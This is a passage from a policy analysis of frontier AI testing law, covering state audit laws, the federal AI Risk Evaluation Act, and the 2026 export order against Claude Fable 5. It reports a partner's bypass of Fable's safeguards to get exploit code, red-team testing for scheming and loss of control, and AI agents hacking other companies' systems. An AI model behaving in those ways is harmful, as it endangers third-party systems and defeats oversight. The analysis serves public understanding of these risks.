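Salib reports that critics of the stronger bills also objected that states lack the staff to enforce such technical laws, that compliance falls hardest on smaller and open-source developers, and that there may be too few independent auditors. He replies that complaints about vague terms, limited resources and uneven burdens would apply to almost any law. This reply is less convincing on the possible shortage of auditors, because the field is so small and a law that requires audits depends directly on it.

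Salib also predicted that states would copy one another's laws rather than write incompatible ones. They did, but they copied California's disclosure law instead of the stronger bill he was defending.

### Illinois and the auditor's fee

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It had passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see it as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead stresses that all three states now use the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Most of the Illinois Act will be familiar to a developer that already complies with California's law, with the audit as the main exception.

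The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. From then on, a developer above the $500 million revenue threshold must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, release reports and truthful statements. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with expertise in frontier AI safety. The auditor can see any unredacted materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require that they be read on the premises and forbid note-taking.

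The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This audit differs considerably from pre-deployment evaluation. It happens once a year, regardless of when the developer releases its models, and the auditor does not have to test any model. The auditor checks whether the company followed the Act and its own framework, so Larch can get a clean report by faithfully following a framework that requires little. The audit will matter more for a company with a detailed framework, because departing from the framework is itself a violation. If an auditor finds that Larch skipped a promised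 test, the attorney general can use that finding to start building a case.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids either from holding a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. Bullock considers the provisions well designed but expects a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. In Bullock's view, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after a disaster would eventually discourage companies from hiring auditors that approve them without real scrutiny.

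The ban on result-based fees does not solve this, because an auditor who reports serious failings will collect the full fee but may not be hired again the next year. So few developers are large enough to need an audit that losing one could cost a small firm much of its income. Companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those firms work to detailed standards and answer to regulators. The Illinois Act refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and Bullock points out that it gives no agency explicit power to define these.

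Publication should help somewhat, because others can criticise the auditor's methods and a firm that misses an obvious failing may be publicly associated with it. But the developer makes the redactions, and the Illinois Act gives the attorney general access to the report "with redactions", whereas SB 1047 would have given access to the full version. The Illinois Act penalises only developers, while SB 1047 would also have let the state seek penalties from auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly.

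Illinois could instead have hired the auditors itself, rather than letting companies choose them, and paid for them from the fees it will already charge large developers to cover the cost of running the Act. Bullock thinks the state lacks the capacity to run a complex audit programme and would rather have a federal agency license the reviewers. Illinois's version is still worth having while no federal scheme exists, because an auditor with access to unredacted documents can discover things that a reader of a published framework cannot. The first audits are more than a year away, and it is not known how much the auditors will be willing to report.

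### The laws compared

| Law and status | Coverage | Outside evaluation | Effect on release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Yearly audit | Ban if risk is unreasonable | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Disclose extent, if any | Publish a report by release | $1 million per violation |
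| New York RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Accounts differ on an audit | Ban if risk is unreasonable | $10 million to $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Closely matches SB 53 | Disclose extent, if any | Publish a report | Lower than in the passed version |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Closely matches SB 53 | Disclose extent, if any; yearly audit | File a statement and publish a report by release | $1 million, then $3 million |

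The dates hold unless Congress overrides the state laws first.

### The four questions in the three states

No state requires a developer to let outsiders test a model. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an audit of their compliance, while California and New York only require them to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

A developer does not have to wait for an evaluator or an official before releasing a model. In California and Illinois, it must publish its report by the time it releases the model. Illinois also has a requirement that looks more like a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the model's safety. A company that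 fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

A bad test result can stop a release only if the developer has committed in its own framework to withhold the model, and the developer can change that framework. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the same result could have made the release illegal.

The findings go first to the public, through published reports, and to attorneys general who may want to enforce the law. They may also shape later legislation. From 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must send legislators a yearly report that aggregates information about safety incidents and recommends any changes to the Act.

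## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: compulsory testing to inform Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would require developers to let outsiders test their most capable models, which none of the three state laws does. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and developers could not release these models without taking part. A year later the sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley said he wanted "a little more process" around the administration's informal testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January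 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives its testing programme the research purpose of providing Congress with "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight". It also makes taking part a condition of release. Much of the argument about the bill comes from people who noticed only one of these features.

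### Who would have to take part

S. 2938 covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. California uses the same threshold but puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, while S. 2938 has no revenue or cost floor. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce. A startup that substantially retrained a large open model for medical work would therefore count as a developer, but it could not comply if the department asked for the original training data, which it never had. This looks like a drafting accident, and an exemption for companies that hand over everything they have would fix it.

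The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, so an administration could not widen or narrow the law by itself. The threshold might also stay the same while the number of models above it grows quickly.

The bill does not exempt models already on the market. It defines "deploy" to include providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company would have to comply to keep serving its existing customers. The ban on releasing models without complying has no delayed start date, although the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Developers would therefore have to participate in a programme that might not exist for up to three months. A court would probably not fine a developer for failing to do so, but a company planning a launch in that period would still face some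 legal risk.

### What developers would hand over

Developers would have to participate in the programme and give the energy secretary, on request, any material necessary to carry it out. A request could include:

- the system's underlying code
- its training data
- its weights
- its "interface engine or other implementation"
- detailed information about its training and architecture

This would give the testers full white-box access, but the department could instead ask only for a version of the model with its safeguards off.

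A developer that violated either duty, or released a model while in violation, would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year in violation would cost at least $365 million, or 73 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and under 2 per cent for one with $20 billion. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. At the minimum rate, that seems doubtful for a company with a very profitable model to sell. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or how developers could contest it, so both would depend on general federal law.

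### What the tests would look for

The department would "offer standardized and classified testing" to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, use of the system as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. Red teams with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers would try to bypass the model's safeguards. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend measures for containing them.

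Some of the bill's definitions are too loose to test against. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator has told it to write 200. Another kind of adverse incident is a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Testing an unreleased model can't reveal much about its effect on jobs, which depends on how many employers adopt it and how they use it. Researchers could work around these definitions by designing narrower tests. The problem would be much worse if the bill had a pass mark, because developers would have to satisfy the definitions as written.

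According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has warned that testing before release "is not enough". He wants such testing paired with reporting of harmful events after release. S. 2938 defines adverse AI incidents at length but does not require anyone to report them.

### The plan for Congress

Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI. If the department took its full 90 days to start the programme, the first recommendation would be based on about nine months of testing. The secretary would update the recommendation at least once a year until the programme ended, which would happen seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed the programme.

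The plan would analyse the test results, including any signs that models could replicate themselves or automate AI development. It would outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically, and suggest whether oversight needed a new agency or more money. It would also have to recommend "evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". This is an odd instruction to give researchers, because it partly assumes that regulation is needed before the research begins, and the tests might show that licensing is unnecessary. A secretary who reached that conclusion could presumably recommend very light requirements.

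The public might learn little from the programme, because the bill does not require the department to publish anything and much of the testing would be classified. But Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) quotes Blumenthal as saying that the programme would provide "the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI while avoiding many of its pitfalls.

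### One release under the bill

Suppose S. 2938 is law, the programme is running, and Larch finishes training a model above the threshold on 1 February. Larch can start using the model in-house that day, without notifying the department or waiting for a test. If the department knew the model existed, it could probably ask for it, because the definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a training run, and the duty to supply material does not depend on a planned release.

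Larch plans to release the model on 22 March. On 1 March the department requests the weights and a description of the training, and Larch supplies both within a week. The testers find that the model, with its safeguards off, can break into seven of ten simulated utility networks. They finish on 20 March and recommend stronger safeguards. Larch can still lawfully release the model unchanged on 22 March, because it has participated and supplied what the department requested.

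If the testers are only half done on 22 March, Larch can argue that it has already participated, but the department can reply that participating means staying until the tests are over. The bill does not define "participate", and its instruction to "offer" testing suggests that a developer might be able to decline. If Larch goes ahead and a court later finds that it was in violation for 60 days, the fine will be at least $60 million. Its lawyers will probably tell it to wait, though the bill sets no limit on how long the tests can take.

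Requests for material could also cause delay. If the department asks for all the training data on 21 March, Larch may need weeks to assemble it, and releasing the model in the meantime would be risky. The bill limits requests to what the programme needs but does not limit their number or timing, so the department could keep making them after release. If Larch then refused one, it would be in violation each day it kept selling the model.

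There might also be no delay, because the bill provides no new funding and a department with few testers might request nothing from Larch before 22 March. The length of any delay would depend mainly on the department's staffing and how it used its discretion.

### Approval, vetoes and nationalization

The bill contains no safety criteria and no approval step, though early coverage often described it as a licence. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not release a model until it met "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* referred to "testing and approval before deployment". The bill also does not require developers to make a model safer, although the Reason article complained that they would have to spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools".

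Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. "Veto point" is more accurate than "approval", because an official could hold up a model by repeatedly asking for more material, without ever finding the model dangerous. But that would misuse a power that covers only necessary material, and Larch could challenge the requests in court. A licensing authority, by contrast, could refuse Larch a license because of the seven networks.

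The bill would require the department to develop policy options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The bill would not give the department power to take over a company. Reason found the nationalization provision ominous but correctly described it as a duty to recommend measures.

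The *Review* (2025) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News makes a more careful criticism. It accepts that the department would get no regulatory oversight of developers, but fairly calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because refusing to provide information carries a penalty. Its claim that the programme is "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort" is too confident, since the programme expires by default and Congress would have to vote for anything stronger. Still, a yearly recommendation on licensing would keep the idea in front of Congress.

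### The Blackburn draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the same programme in a much larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she announced in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft's testing provisions repeat S. 2938 almost word for word but leave out that bill's statement of purposes. The department would still have to report to Congress, so the research would be much the same.

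The draft does improve the timing. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the act would generally take effect 180 days after enactment. If the department set up the programme within the 90 days allowed, developers could join it before the bar on release began.

Another part of the draft includes the Future of AI Innovation Act, which sets confidentiality rules for information that companies voluntarily give CAISI. The draft has no matching protection for the weights that the same companies would have to give the Energy Department.

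### Duplication and stolen weights

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacks Blackburn's version, but its objections to the testing programme apply equally to S. 2938. The foundation agrees that the government needs to be able to evaluate frontier models, but asks why Congress would build a second testing body in another department, in 90 days and with no new money, when CAISI already works with developers and the national laboratories.

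Neither text explains the choice. Biometric Update points out that the Energy Department has expertise in national security research and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which is a reason to use it for classified tests. But Congress could avoid duplication by giving the same compulsory powers to CAISI. The foundation would oppose that too, because it regards voluntary testing as "a healthy equilibrium" that lawmakers should reinforce. This view was more plausible in April 2026, when the foundation published its critique, than after CAISI's troubles later that year.

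The objection about theft is more serious. A model's weights can fit on a thumb drive, and the foundation says they are the product of billions of dollars in research and investment. A thief who copied them could also remove the model's safeguards. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and the foundation doubts that the Energy Department can protect one. It counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. It also cites the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks, and a July 2025 breach at a Kansas City plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

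S. 2938 requires classified testing in the same cases as the Blackburn draft, and neither requires the department to keep the weights on a classified system. Congress could fix this by having officials test the model on the developer's machines, or in a sealed facility with no outside connection. The bill already allows the department to work that way, but if it were short of time and money, it might find a copy of the weights more convenient. The objection matters much less when a developer is about to publish the weights anyway.

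### What supporters hope for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the danger of superintelligent AI, published a favourable analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by an author writing in a personal capacity. The author argues that the programme would show the government what developers are building, give it the technical ability to assess models, and force Congress to consider permanent oversight. The author also values the "precedent for imposing costs, even small ones" on AI development when necessary.

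Before release, developers would have to disclose only what the department requested, not "essentially all information about the system," as the author writes. The author regrets that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use, since a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone outside the company had access to it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the bill both as regulation and as a source of evidence for future regulation. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, welcoming "rules of the road to protect the public". Many of the programme's supporters therefore want the stricter rules that some critics expect it to lead to.

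But the case for compulsory testing does not depend on those hopes. If Congress learns only about models that companies volunteer for testing, it will have a poor basis for deciding whether the whole industry needs regulation.

### Does compulsory disclosure take trade secrets?

The Foundation for American Innovation's complaint about handing trade secrets to the government can also be made on constitutional grounds. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule.

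Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to sell pesticides. The agency could use some of the data when it considered rivals' products, and could disclose some of it to the public. The Court's decision depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978, because Monsanto knew how the agency might use the data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell.

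On that reasoning, a challenge to S. 2938 would be weak from the outset, because developers would know the conditions before they submitted anything and the bill does not guarantee them confidentiality. Giving a secret to officials who keep it also reduces its value far less than publishing it. Other federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. A developer would have a better claim if the department revealed the developer's methods to competitors.

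But developers would have two good arguments. The first is that Monsanto concerned hazardous products. The Supreme Court read it that way in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), a case about raisins, and refused to treat selling ordinary produce as a special benefit that the government could exchange for someone's property. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a pesticide or ordinary produce. The second argument is that the exchange is hard to describe as voluntary. The company Monsanto could have kept its data by not selling its pesticides, but S. 2938 arguably requires a developer to supply material even if it has no plans to release the model, and fines it for refusing.

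A developer that won its case would usually get compensation, and the programme could continue. The compensation might be very large for weights that cost billions of dollars to produce. Congress could lower the risk by allowing the department to use the material only for tests and requiring it to keep the material secret.

### Does the release bar restrain speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law barring its release until the developer satisfies an agency could be a prior restraint. The law on this is unsettled, and Reason calls AI companies' free-speech protections "legally ambiguous".

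Courts have faced a similar question about computer code. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a licensing rule for exporting encryption source code was a prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never ruled on the question. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld restrictions aimed at what the code does.

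The approach in Corley seems to suit S. 2938 better. Programmers read source code, and Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish his to explain an idea. Nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way, and the department would test whether the model can attack a network, regardless of the opinions it expresses. The free-speech argument is stronger for a developer who publishes weights for other researchers to study than for a company that sells access to a chatbot.

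The missing deadline would be the bill's main weakness in such a case. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a short, fixed period and that the courts must be able to review the decision promptly. S. 2938 guarantees neither, so a court that applied the same standard to AI models could strike down the release bar for that reason alone. Congress could address much of this objection, and most of the concern about delay, by letting developers release a model after a set number of days even if testing was unfinished.

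### The four questions applied to S. 2938

Participation is compulsory for the developer of any model above 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's size.

The bill sets no waiting period, but a developer must be in compliance when it releases a model. Outstanding requests for material would delay a release, and unfinished tests might too.

A bad test result cannot stop a release. The developer can disregard the department's safety recommendations, but not its requests for material.

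The developer receives the findings on its own model, and Congress receives an analysis of the results to help it decide on permanent oversight. The department does not have to publish either.

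## The June 2026 executive order and the export order against Claude Fable 5

While S. 2938 awaited a vote in Congress, President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary system for testing models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law, which is older and compulsory, against two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both from all customers worldwide.

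### Mythos and the postponed signing

Trump had repealed many of the Biden administration's AI rules within hours of returning to office. His administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026).

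By early May the White House was considering a formal review of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block their release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives but called the event off. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, industry leaders had objected to a planned 90-day review window.

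The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the postponed draft as nearly identical, so it is unclear how much else changed.

### Who gets the model, and when

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model has crossed it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

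This threshold tracks the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but a developer cannot work out a model's score on a secret test in advance. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether their models are covered, though the order lets them ask during development.

Under the order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early so that they can help secure critical infrastructure. News reports often counted the 30 days back from public release, which would normally come later. The order sets no limit on the gap between the two releases.

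Suppose Larch wants to let water utilities use its model for two weeks before releasing it to the public on 22 March. It would give the utilities access on 8 March and could give the government access from 6 February, 44 days before the public release. It could also give the government a single day of access, or skip the process.

The partner stage is the most useful part of the design because it gives defenders time to act on what the model can do. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

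Section 3(c) of the order states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The R Street Institute reads this as a bar on licensing, which goes further than the text. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers and gives companies no new rights to enforce in court. An agency that already had the power to require licences could therefore still try to use it on an AI model, and the developer could not rely on section 3(c) to stop it.

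Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction. But he worried that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, O'Brien reported. Londoño gave the example of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

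### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger ones, went on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

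At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

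Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in public. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and by his account the company refused.

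The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. The government published no evidence. Its best argument may be that Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a small gap in the safeguards could have been a sign of larger ones that would expose far more dangerous abilities. That would have justified urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason to force a withdrawal in one evening, since no tester had found a method that unlocked Fable's hacking abilities broadly.

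According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. When asked who did the analysis, he named CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Without CAISI's findings, outsiders cannot tell how the evaluation supported the order.

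### Is using a model an export?

Export controls let the Commerce Department require licences for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company, without public consultation, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the breadth of the Claude Fable 5 letter was unprecedented.

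Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation under the same Act, allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

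The export order is weakest in treating access to Fable as an export. A Fable customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

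The department could reply that foreign rivals can partly copy a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country already exempts compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from it.

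Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. Under this theory, the department could restrict those answers, but it could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop them. The legal question would therefore depend on the disputed facts about the safeguards.

The order's breadth was also hard to defend. The regulation concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including employees of ordinary customers. One such customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left the question unsettled.

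### Eighteen days offline

The government eased the controls for defenders first. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

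OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI supplied customer names and officials gave feedback. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the first group at around 20 organisations. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

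OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It presented its cooperation as voluntary, though it was in a poor position to refuse after its main rival had lost its best product two weeks earlier.

### Was it licensing?

Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a critic of S. 2938, called it an "informal" licensing regime. The R Street Institute wrote that the Fable order was the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed.

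The description is literally true for foreign nationals, because Anthropic had to apply for a licence before serving them. Anthropic needed no licence to serve American customers, but they lost access too. The order differed from preclearance because nobody had to approve Fable before its launch. The government acted three days after the launch, so the order worked more like a product recall. The GPT-5.6 arrangement was closer to a release gate, since officials were clearing customers before the model became generally available.

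In his July testimony, Kessler connected the voluntary system to the compulsory power. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer can still decline to take part, but it would have to consider that the office might limit distribution of its models.

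Some critics of the Fable order wanted the government to have the power to block AI models, but through a different process. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported a power to block models in extraordinary situations, but thought this decision did not follow a clear, rules-based process.

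### A secret testing framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House announced on 3 August that it was complete. Officials went through it with invited companies the next day but decided not to publish it. They did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026).

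People at the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security storage, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Officials from several offices would take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which reduces the risk of testing a different version from the one customers get.

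The framework's exclusion of open models is a serious gap. Testing before release is most valuable for these models because nobody can recall their weights once they are published. A voluntary American process would also have little influence over Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models.

The government has said little about why the framework is secret. The June order requires the cyber benchmark to be classified, but it does not require the framework to be secret. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), which claims discretion more than it gives a reason. A Semafor columnist suggested, more sympathetically, that the science of testing is so immature that there is not yet much to hide.

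The Cato Institute made the fullest case against the secrecy. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that the secrecy violates the rule of law and risks making the system as prescriptive as licensing. Without knowing the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government cleared a model out of favouritism or objected to one because of a grudge. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold details that would help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

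Londoño's conclusion, that a framework raising more questions than it answers is worse than none, goes too far. It assumes the main purpose of testing is to reassure the public. The June order is mostly about protecting computer networks, and a secret review can still lead a developer to fix a model or give a bank time to patch its software. But he is right that the public has no reason to trust a model more because it went through a process nobody can examine.

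Secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor reported that companies that were not at the briefings may not know enough about the framework to volunteer. In September a coalition that included Americans for Prosperity, Public Citizen and the R Street Institute, groups that seldom agree about regulation, asked Trump to publish it. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

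### The accord of 29 September

By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, a proposal for 45 days of access before release met an objection in the Senate. The same day, Trump and technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch, with "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight.

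The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. These audits would cover more than the June order's benchmark, which measures what a model can do when asked to attack, because they would also examine what it does without being asked.

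Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it gives nobody the legal power to hold back a model. A company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", and the text leaves room for future laws or regulations. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

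### Discretion compared with a statute

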